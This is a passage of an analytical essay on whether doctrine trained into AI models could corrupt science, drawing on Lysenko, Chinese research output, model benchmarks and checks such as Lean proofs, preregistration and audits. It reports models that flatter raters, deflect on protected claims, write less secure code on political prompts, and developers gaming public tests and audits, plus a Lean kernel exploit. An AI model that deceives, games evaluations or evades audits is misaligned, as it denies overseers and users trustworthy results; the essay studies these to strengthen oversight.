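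*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) examines a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. When AI gives them the answer instead, shared knowledge shrinks, and beyond some point a more accurate AI can leave everyone worse off. Kallel notes a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, but concludes that collapse is not guaranteed. Doctrine would make the loss worse, since the people most likely to notice a false claim that doctrine protects are those who have learned the subject from its evidence.

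### What the ruler sees

In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chancellor of China's Qin dynasty, is said to have brought a deer to court, called it a horse and noted which officials disagreed. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) uses the story to describe a ruler whose adviser controls everything the ruler could check. It argues that AI trained to please the people who rate it could leave its users as confident and badly informed as that ruler.

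A doctrine-trained model affirms a protected claim whether or not it is true, so its agreement, like public support in a harsh regime, is no evidence that the claim is true. A minister who doesn't realise this can be badly misled. Suppose he thinks a protected claim has a 30% chance of being true and asks two models, believing that each has only a 10% chance of agreeing if the claim is false, independently of the other. By the earlier formula for public support, their agreement will raise his estimate to 98%.

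Nobody has documented a government making a bad decision because its own AI repeated its doctrine. The main reason to doubt that this will happen is that a government should know which doctrine it ordered the AI to repeat. But the official reading the answer ten years later may not be the one who ordered the training, and cautious companies protect more claims than the government listed. Officials who do know about the training could still misread the answers, as American analysts misread Soviet slogans about cybernetics despite knowing that Soviet newspapers were not free.

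### Where the Soviet comparison fails

Models do not feel fear as Soviet scientists did, so using them for research removes the informers and ambitious rivals Lysenko needed. It also removes the people who complied in public and waited. Soviet breeders kept using genetics under Michurin's name, and some 300 scientists signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko. A model may retain the correct answer in its parameters, but it will not organise opposition. The companies that train models can still be afraid, and their caution ends up in the models.

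Soviet science had no equivalent to copying an AI model either. The police badly damaged Soviet plant science by arresting a few dozen people, but arrests could not destroy a model that people in other countries have downloaded. Anyone who has stored a version from before the doctrine training can run it decades later. However, Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in a model's parameters are copied with it.

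Retraining a model is also far quicker than replacing professors. Lysenko's followers still headed departments after 1964, whereas a Qwen3 model gave most of the facts it had been withholding after fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, intervened earlier in training by filtering Russian state propaganda out of the pre-training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law bans some alternatives to the state's view, so Russian web pages on those topics disproportionately express only that view.

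Another developer could use the same filter to keep the propaganda and remove the rest. The experiment by Waight and colleagues, which used 6,400 documents, suggests that pushing a model towards doctrine also takes little data. In the Soviet Union, 13 years passed between Lysenko's speech about class enemies and the end of genetics teaching, whereas an updated model could reach every laboratory in a country on the same day.

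A government that dropped a protected claim could correct its models within weeks. But the papers the old models had written would remain in the literature, and it would take years to train new specialists and repeat the field trials that nobody had recorded properly.

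## Can a state keep its doctrine and still lead in AI research?

A government might accept damage to history and epidemiology if its chemistry, physics and AI stayed strong. Some writers think this is impossible, because control of thought eventually weakens all of a country's science. Others think a state can control a few political subjects and lead the world in the rest, much as Soviet physics thrived while the party suppressed genetics. China is the best test, because its government has tightened political control of universities since Xi Jinping took power in 2012 while spending heavily on research.

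### The case against control

Soviet physics shows that Polanyi overstated the harm of central direction, but a more careful version of his argument is harder to dismiss. If researchers in neighbouring fields check each other's work, then forbidding them to question one claim also weakens the checks on related claims. Researchers can't know which subject officials will care about next, so they avoid more subjects than they have to.

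Censorship also makes ordinary research harder. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) compares it to a tax on information and cites Peking University's 2013 internet fees, which were $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the Chinese internet and $14.50 for the whole web. After China blocked Google in 2014, inventors in China drew on a narrower range of technologies than inventors in nearby regions, and the effect was larger in fields close to science.

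The broadest statistics come from Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, who compared academic freedom with patents in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. They estimated that raising academic freedom by one standard deviation increases patent applications by 41% and citations to patents by 29%. In a summary by the University of Luxembourg, one of them predicts that the worldwide decline in academic freedom from 2011 to 2021 will reduce global capacity to innovate by 4–6%. But an average over 157 countries is a poor guide to a country as large as China, which has filed more patents than any other since 2011 despite having very little academic freedom.

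### The case for a fence

Most science has no bearing on a government's right to rule. The Chinese Communist Party has a political stake in how historians describe 1989, but not in how a catalyst works. It also wants better weapons, medicines and exports, so it has good reason to let chemists disagree openly.

Loren Graham, the historian of Soviet science, asked whether science needs political freedom or money more. A review in MIT Technology Review calls his answer disturbing, because the Soviet Union repressed its scientists "atrociously" while supporting them heavily. If he is right that money matters more, a rich state can buy much of what Polanyi thought only freedom could provide.

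### China's record

The Nature Index counts contributions to articles in 177 leading journals and one conference. According to *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026), China's output rose 22.4% from 2024 to 2025, and nine of the top ten institutions are now Chinese. China leads in five of the seven subject areas and has 53% of the chemistry total, against 15% for the United States, according to Ehangzhou's *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026), on the Hangzhou city government's website. The United States leads in the other two, health and social sciences, and has nine of the top ten institutions in social science.

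A fence would produce roughly that pattern, but so could money. In *The rise of China in academic research*, Cozariuc, Laeven and Popov analysed 327,628 articles published in 40 top journals between 2000 and 2022. In 2006 the Chinese government launched a plan that favoured physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. By 2022 China's output in those fields was roughly 85% higher than in the comparison group, mathematics and economics. Doctrine might explain why economics lagged, but mathematics also lagged, and it has no protected claims.

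Economics did lag further than mathematics, so doctrine may explain part of the gap. Funding decisions are also partly political. After the student protests of 1989, the government shifted support from the humanities and social sciences to science and engineering, so a field may be poorly funded because officials distrust it.

A defender of Polanyi could reply that China relies on discoveries made in freer countries. Chen and Esposito (2026) tested this in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* by matching scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with 38 million papers and tracing each phrase to the country where it first appeared. The reply holds up well for ideas more than ten years old, of which 41% came from the United States and 3% from China. For newer ideas, China's share rose from 7% in 2000 to 46% in 2025, while the American share fell from 21% to 12%. The 46%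 may overstate China's contribution, because inventors probably pick up phrases coined nearby more readily and a new phrase need not be an important idea. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that China simply relies on other countries' discoveries.

The best evidence of harm comes from Chinese universities. *Power and the Direction of Research* (Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou, 2022) uses software to compare the papers of social science faculty with those of their leaders at 109 leading Chinese universities from 1990 to 2019. When a new leader took over, the faculty's research moved towards that leader's topics almost at once. Similarity rose by 81% of the usual similarity between two colleagues who had never written together. Party secretaries had more influence than department heads, although they are rarely leading scholars. New leaders at universities in Singapore had no such effect.

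Citations fell when a less productive leader replaced a more productive one and rose when the reverse happened, so much of the damage depends on who gets the job. The study covers only social science, where even someone who believes a state can keep doctrine out of technical research would expect harm.

The evidence that control reaches natural science is weaker. Han, Liu and colleagues interviewed 40 Chinese researchers in science and engineering, who generally complained of too much control from above. Forty interviews can't measure how much that control hinders research. Writing in Diplomatic Courier, Acemoglu concluded more broadly from his own study that state-led innovation was starting to reach its limits and that China was lagging even in AI. China's progress in AI since then makes that conclusion look premature.

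### How far behind are China's models?

Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their best models, so anyone can download and test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

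Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models from any country have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Estimates also depend on whether the tests are public, since developers can train on public tests, by accident or on purpose. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93%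 of the time. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

The gap between Chinese and American models was larger in programming and hacking, on which the party has no official view, than in science. This counts against doctrine as the cause. On FrontierScience, a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek scored 74%, GPT-5.5 79% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 72%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports a similar gap in a joint British and American test of hacking, where Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%.

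Chips and money are more likely causes of the gap. DW (2026) describes how American export controls cut Chinese companies off from the most advanced chips, and how those companies built models on "good enough" technology and narrowed a lag of up to five years to a few months. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* notes that companies releasing open models have kept the gap stable on far smaller budgets than their closed rivals.

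If content rules caused the whole gap, and chips and money none of it, the rules set Chinese developers back about three months on Raschka's figures, or eight on CAISI's. The real delay is probably much smaller, though it could be larger than the gap, because Chinese developers may also have gained time by learning from American models. Amazon faces no political test and no export controls, yet its best open model, Ergo, trailed Kimi by about three months. Amazon may have kept a better model private.

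### What do content rules cost a model?

Few researchers have directly measured how much political training harms a model's abilities. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), a Qwen model kept most of its general test scores after researchers removed most of its political refusals. The refusals therefore seem fairly separate from the model's other abilities, but the result doesn't show how good the model would have been if Alibaba had never trained it to refuse.

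Political answers may not spread easily to other models either. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other not. The DeepSeek model's output denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's output described "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and can't explain why the censorship failed to carry over.

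Developers also seem to apply doctrine mostly where Chinese officials will look. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A Chinese chemist who works in English might hardly notice the restrictions.

Political doctrine can affect a model's technical work. CrowdStrike tested one model, DeepSeek-R1, and found that it wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet. Such effects matter more for AI than they did for Soviet science. Soviet physicists and historians were different people, and a physicist could sit through a political lecture without becoming worse at physics. But a Chinese physicist and a Chinese historian may both rely on the same model, so any side effect of its political training affects them both.

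### The sciences closest to protected claims

Aggregate scores barely cover the subjects where doctrine is likely to do the most harm, such as epidemiology. In spring 2020, Chinese universities announced that papers on the origin of the coronavirus needed approval from central government officials before submission. China's government later reported about 60,000 hospital deaths from Covid between early December 2022 and 12 January 2023, after it dropped its strict controls. Researchers in Seattle, who had to work from university obituaries and internet searches, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 that December and January. The two figures count different things, and the larger one extrapolates from a small sample, but with better Chinese data the researchers would not have needed such an indirect method.

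In economics and demography, officials can stop publishing data. The unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, and the statistics bureau suspended the series in August. The bureau resumed publishing in January 2024 with students excluded, and the new rate was 14.9%. There is a reasonable case for leaving out students who want part-time work, but the change came soon after a record high, and economists can't directly compare the new figures with the old ones.

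The clearest case of a rejected result comes from the field of history. For two decades the Chinese government paid scholars to write an enormous official history of the Qing, China's last dynasty. Officials rejected the draft in 2023, ostensibly for political incorrectness, according to *Bureaucratization of scientific research in China*, and the project continues with less money. Many foreign historians describe the Qing as an empire that conquered China along with Tibet and Xinjiang, but the party teaches that both regions have been part of China since ancient times.

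This doctrine extends into genetics. In 2019 an official government paper on the history of Xinjiang stated that the Uyghurs are not descendants of the Turks. Geneticists can study such claims about ancestry, and they find that Uyghurs have mixed eastern and western Eurasian ancestry. It is unclear whether the paper has stopped any research, because there would be no record of studies that nobody proposed.

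Climate science is exposed to political pressure in some countries and not in others. China's leaders accept that people are warming the planet, and Chinese institutions hold nine of the top ten places in earth and environmental science. In April 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the roughly 400 scientists preparing the next US national climate assessment. American climate scientists can still publish elsewhere, but their field is under more pressure than any other science in the United States, even though it would not count as vulnerable in China.

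### Russia's other problems

Russia has much weaker models than China, and Kuteynikov and Popovets argue that Russia's new AI law puts control ahead of capability. Sberbank, Yandex, T-Bank and the telephone company MTS lead Russian development, and all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. They also rely on Chinese work. Sberbank, for example, trains its GigaChat model from scratch but follows a design by DeepSeek. The four companies' models don't appear in international rankings, and they fall well outside the top ten in Russian-language ones.

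The law can't have caused this, since its test of values doesn't take effect until March 2027. Export controls bar sales of advanced Western chips to Russia, and its own designs are years away. Developers use Chinese chips and Western ones bought before the controls or smuggled in. Russia has also lost many of the people it would need. Its digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

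These causes are separate from the content rules but not from politics. The same government started the war, brought on the sanctions and made it a crime to contradict the army's account, which gave specialists another reason to leave. Many Chinese scientists, by contrast, have returned from abroad. Some of the pressure on them came from the United States, where the Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to investigate researchers with Chinese ties. Afterwards, citations to researchers in China who had worked with Americans fell by 13% relative to those who had worked with Europeans. That loss is part of China's shortfall, but China's doctrine did not cause it.

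### Evidence that would decide it

In chemistry, physics and the building of AI models, the evidence so far favors the view that a state can keep its doctrine out of research and still lead. Those who agree with Polanyi can still argue that the damage takes a generation to appear. Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute.

| Evidence | If control weakens all science | If the fence holds |
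|---|---|---|
| New party secretaries in physics and chemistry departments | Topics shift and citations can fall, as in social science | Little change |
| Two copies of one model, only one with political training | The politically trained copy does worse at ordinary science | Scores differ only on political subjects |
| Subjects that researchers must avoid | The list spreads into natural science | The list stays about as long as it is |
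| Major new ideas over the next 20 years | China's share stalls despite its spending | China's share keeps growing with its spending |

Comparing two models would be quickest. A Chinese developer could fine-tune two copies of one pre-trained model, differing only in the political examples, and give both the same private science tests and datasets to analyse. This might take weeks, since developers already have the pre-trained model and the examples. Outsiders could run a rougher version by adding political training to a downloaded model.

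Studying the departments would take longer, but Acemoglu and colleagues' method should work there with little change. The last test is the slowest because students who entered Chinese universities when Xi took power are now in their early thirties, and few of them run laboratories yet.

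## What would keep such research open to correction?

In 1965 a commission used records from Lysenko's farm to refute his claims about milk, but the Academy could send people in only after Khrushchev fell from power. A good check on research by doctrine-trained AI would let people examine the evidence without waiting for a change of leader. Mathematicians already have a check that comes close to this.

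### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean translates the proof into a long chain of elementary steps. The kernel, a small part of the program, tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains. If a file establishes that *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, the kernel will accept *a* ≤ *c* because it follows from the rules. If the file establishes only *a* ≤ *b*, the kernel rejects that step.

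The proof checker Lean tests each step of a proof, and neither the author's standing nor a party secretary's endorsement affects the result. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how a journal returned a long paper by Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, on a famous problem about magic squares without a full review. The reviewer thought that such a proof almost certainly hid a mistake and advised him to rewrite it in Lean. Fukui spent months doing so with AI agents, and the work exposed a step that his paper had never proved.

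When a proof is written as code that a computer can check, anyone can rerun the check, so nobody has to trust the institution that ran it. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 175,187 files of Lean code. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code themselves, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland posted his results as they came in. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independently written checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

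The checkers can also have bugs. Lean's release notes for July 2026 describe one that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept any theorem, true or false. A second checker did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who found the bug, showed that one file could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in the second checker. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction unless standard set theory contains one. That proof doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers also wrote a version in another programming language.

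Breitner (2026), who created con-leche and describes its development in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in a public collection and has not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. But the post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both AI and people.

Misleading people through a theorem's statement is much easier than through its proof, because Lean's kernel checks only that the proof establishes what the file states. In September OpenAI's agents produced a Lean-checked proof that a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down, but reviewers still had to check that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim, as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. A ministry could have an agent prove that a seed treatment raises yields, on the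 assumption that farm managers report their harvests accurately. The proof would be valid but would not show whether the treatment works. Lean's manual recommends listing the axioms, or unproved starting points, behind a theorem. A sound proof normally needs only three standard ones. But an assumption written into the theorem's statement doesn't appear on that list, so a person still has to read the statement.

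The proof checker Lean could have confirmed part of Kolmogorov's defence of Mendel. It is a theorem that if each seed independently has a three-in-four chance of showing the dominant trait, about 68% of large families should fall within one standard deviation of the expected share. No proof checker could have confirmed that Ermolaeva counted her peas correctly, or that her supposed hybrids were hybrids. Machine-checked proof therefore protects mathematics, the subject that Soviet doctrine damaged least. Nobody was disputing Bernstein's theorems when a publisher stopped his probability textbook over its pages on Mendel.

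A proof checker also doesn't influence what people try to prove. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. OpenAI chose the problems, and a government with enough computers could do the same.

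### Announcing a trial before the harvest

For claims about crops or medicines, the nearest equivalent is advance registration. Before collecting any data, researchers publicly register a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it, and they commit to publishing the result whatever it is. A register also shows how many trials took place, which the official with 55 farm reports needed to know.

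Requiring researchers to register a trial's main outcome in advance seems to make a large difference in medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment. Of the 25 published later, when registration was required, only 2 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care had also improved by then, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

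The four specialists who called for testing vernalization in 1929 were making a modest request. If wheat yields vary between plots by about 20% for ordinary reasons and the technique adds 10%, a randomized trial needs about 16 × (20/10)² = 64 treated plots and 64 untreated ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Repeating it in several regions over three seasons would have taken a few thousand plots at most, whereas farms sowed vernalized seed on tens of thousands of hectares in 1932.

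Vague preregistration is nearly useless when AI agents do the analysis. In the immigration example, fixing the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance cuts the 112 analysis paths to 8, but eight independent paths still give a 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% chance of a false finding. Even with both choices fixed, the agents in Miao and colleagues' study reached different results depending on their beliefs. The plan therefore has to specify both the whole analysis path and the agent. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for studies of agents' behaviour that requires the model, its settings and the exact text of every prompt. Researchers who use agents as analysts could adopt the same rule.

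Registration also has weaker forms, which a careless reader could mistake for the strong one. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents analyse brain scans. In the strictest studies, the full plan is sealed before the run. In others, the agent explores first and the plan is frozen later, or the record is only reviewed once the work is finished.

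A government can defeat registration by deciding which trials may run and who weighs the grain. It can also alter a register that it controls. A researcher can guard against such alterations by sending a digital fingerprint of the plan to an archive abroad, but has no comparable defence against a false grain weight. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the text. It reveals nothing about the plan, but any later edit would produce a different number.

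### Keeping everything the agent tried

People rarely record the analyses they discard. A program can save every analysis an agent runs, with the agent's stated reason for each, so readers could see the other 99 models as well as the chosen one. They could also see how much the answer depends on the analyst. In Miao and colleagues' collection of acceptable analyses, the middle 95% ranged from a strongly significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare (*Z* = −5.3) to a significant positive one (*Z* = 2.9). A published log would let readers see such a range and calculate the m-value of the analyst's preferred result.

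The choice of analyses can reveal a slant. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict from a description of each analysis whether its estimate would be positive. Given one positive and one negative analysis, the program would rate the positive one as more likely to be positive about 92% of the time. A reviewer could use such a tool to check whether a ministry's agents keep choosing analyses that favour the ministry.

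The simplest way to cheat is to run the agent 50 times and submit only one log. An independent laboratory can reduce this risk by running the registered analysis itself, which costs a couple of dollars. Reading the logs takes more work. Gusev and Bernal Neira let agents work for a few weeks on optimization theory and physical science, and they estimate that reviewing the output would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its work. If nobody can read everything, whoever chooses which results get reviewed has a good deal of power.

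Complete records could also have hurt the people who kept Soviet genetics alive. An outside auditor could have used an honest log of Lukyanenko's crosses to see the genetics behind his wheat, but so could an informer. Where dissent is dangerous, recording every step makes it harder to disobey quietly.

### Setting rival models against one another

Models from different countries share many blind spots, but they are unlikely to share one created by a claim that only one government protects. If a paper contains an error that favours such a claim, a home model trained to overlook the error will never catch it. Suppose three foreign models also review the paper, each with a 30% chance of catching the error. If they worked independently, all three would miss it 34% of the time. If their errors were correlated at 0.56, as among the leading models tested earlier, all three would miss it about 54%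 of the time (0.56 × 0.7 + 0.44 × 0.7³). That is far from safe, but much better than relying on the home model alone.

Two brands of AI can be built on the same model. A Russian laboratory that compared Yandex's model with Alibaba's, for example, might be comparing two descendants of Qwen. Foreign models can also give cautious answers about the country concerned, as American ones did in the Oversight Board's tests. And a government can require approved models for official work.

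Soviet scientists did best where they had more than one patron. Georgian party leaders protected Chikobava from Marr's school of linguistics, and physics institutes took in geneticists. Criticism from abroad helped much less. Western biologists disagreed with Lysenko throughout, but after 1948 a Soviet biologist who repeated their arguments risked his job. Similarly, a second AI model is no use to a scientist who is not allowed to cite its answer.

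### Published rules and outside audits

Developers could publish the instructions they give their models, the principles that guide their fine-tuning and the subjects they filter out. Secrecy caused much of the damage in the Soviet campaign against cybernetics, because editors had to guess which articles reflected an order. The Soviet censorship office kept even its list of forbidden subjects secret. If it had published the list, scientists could at least have seen which subjects were not banned.

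Published rules don't include what companies add out of caution, and a developer can omit the 40,000 synthetic documents that implanted a belief. Auditors therefore have to test the model itself. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal. So auditors must write their own requests, submit them in every language the model supports, and count deflections as well as refusals.

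Their method of changing only the place names in a request would work on data too, though nobody seems to have tried it. An auditor could give 100 agents a harvest file labelled with the home country's name and another 100 the same figures under an invented name. If more agents in the first group concluded that an officially favoured seed treatment worked, the figures could not be the reason.

Developers can defeat a known audit by training on its questions. Russia's plan to publish its test questions would make this easy, so auditors need private questions that they change often. They also need access to the model, which is easy to get if anyone can download it but difficult if it runs only inside a ministry.

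Without giving up its doctrine, a government could also make a modest reform by requiring models to refuse openly instead of deflecting. Scientists would then know to look elsewhere for an answer. China's standard discourages open refusal by failing models that refuse too often.

### People who can still judge

Even for the Riemann hypothesis, people who understood both Lean and number theory had to confirm that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could trust the machine check. Alpöge explained that he released only code because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. If mathematicians stopped learning number theory, Lean's kernel would still accept valid proofs, but nobody could judge whether a new statement meant what its author claimed.

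The same applies to breeding and medicine. Universities could have students design and analyse some trials without AI, and funders could pay specialists to repeat a sample of AI results from the raw data. Soviet genetics recovered because some older specialists remained. A government can remove this safeguard slowly by not replacing specialists who retire, and few outsiders will notice while AI keeps producing papers.

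Experts also need to be able to object safely. A secret ballot protected the Academy members who rejected Lysenko's ally in 1964, and the large number of signers helped protect those who signed the 1955 letter. Secure posts and funding from more than one source give similar protection now. Anonymity works well for a proof, which readers can check without knowing who wrote it, but badly for a harvest trial, because readers want to know who took the measurements.

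### When the government says no

A government that wants a doctrine usually will not fund its own auditors, but outsiders can do more on their own with some checks than with others.

| Check | What outsiders can do without consent | What needs consent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Re-run the check on any published proof | Teaching the result at home |
| Registered trials | Run trials abroad | Trials on the country's own farms and patients |
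| Agents' logs | Repeat the analysis if the data are public | The original logs and unpublished data |
| Rival models | Download and run them privately | Using them openly in official research |
| Published rules | Infer some rules from a model's behaviour | The rules themselves |
| Audits | Test any model they can reach | Access to the state's internal models |
| Human experts | Train students and employ émigrés abroad | Posts and teaching at home |
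| Protection for dissenters | Publish their work | Their safety |

Outsiders can sometimes make their own measurements, as American agencies did in the 1970s when they estimated Soviet wheat harvests from satellite images. But this does little for a farmer whose agronomist has to repeat a claim that foreigners know is false. Foreign geneticists were right about Lysenko for decades, yet his followers were still training students in Soviet agricultural colleges after he fell from power.

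Governments sometimes want the truth, however. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that authoritarian rulers have reasons to allow criticism that exposes corrupt or failing officials. China already exempts models that institutes use internally, so a government might permit an uncensored model for crop research while banning it from public use. This would help the research, but Soviet leaders also had frank reports on computing, and secrecy kept most engineers from learning their contents.

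One reason for hope is that doctrine may not erase what a model has learned. Casademunt and colleagues recovered censored facts from Qwen3, so a country's own models might preserve the facts needed for a correction until someone is allowed to ask for them. Similarly, a copy of *Cybernetics* survived the Soviet campaign against the field in a secret military library, where Kitov read it. The book mattered because he and his allies spent about three years getting a defence of it into print. A model can also preserve suppressed knowledge, but people would still have to defend that knowledge publicly.

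The reply also holds only if the model learned the knowledge. If developers filter the pre-training text, there is little to recover, and the methods that reveal a withheld fact may not work on an implanted belief. A later model trained mostly on the output of censored ones would contain less of the original knowledge. Retraining also cannot supply the results of trials that no one ran while the doctrine was in force.
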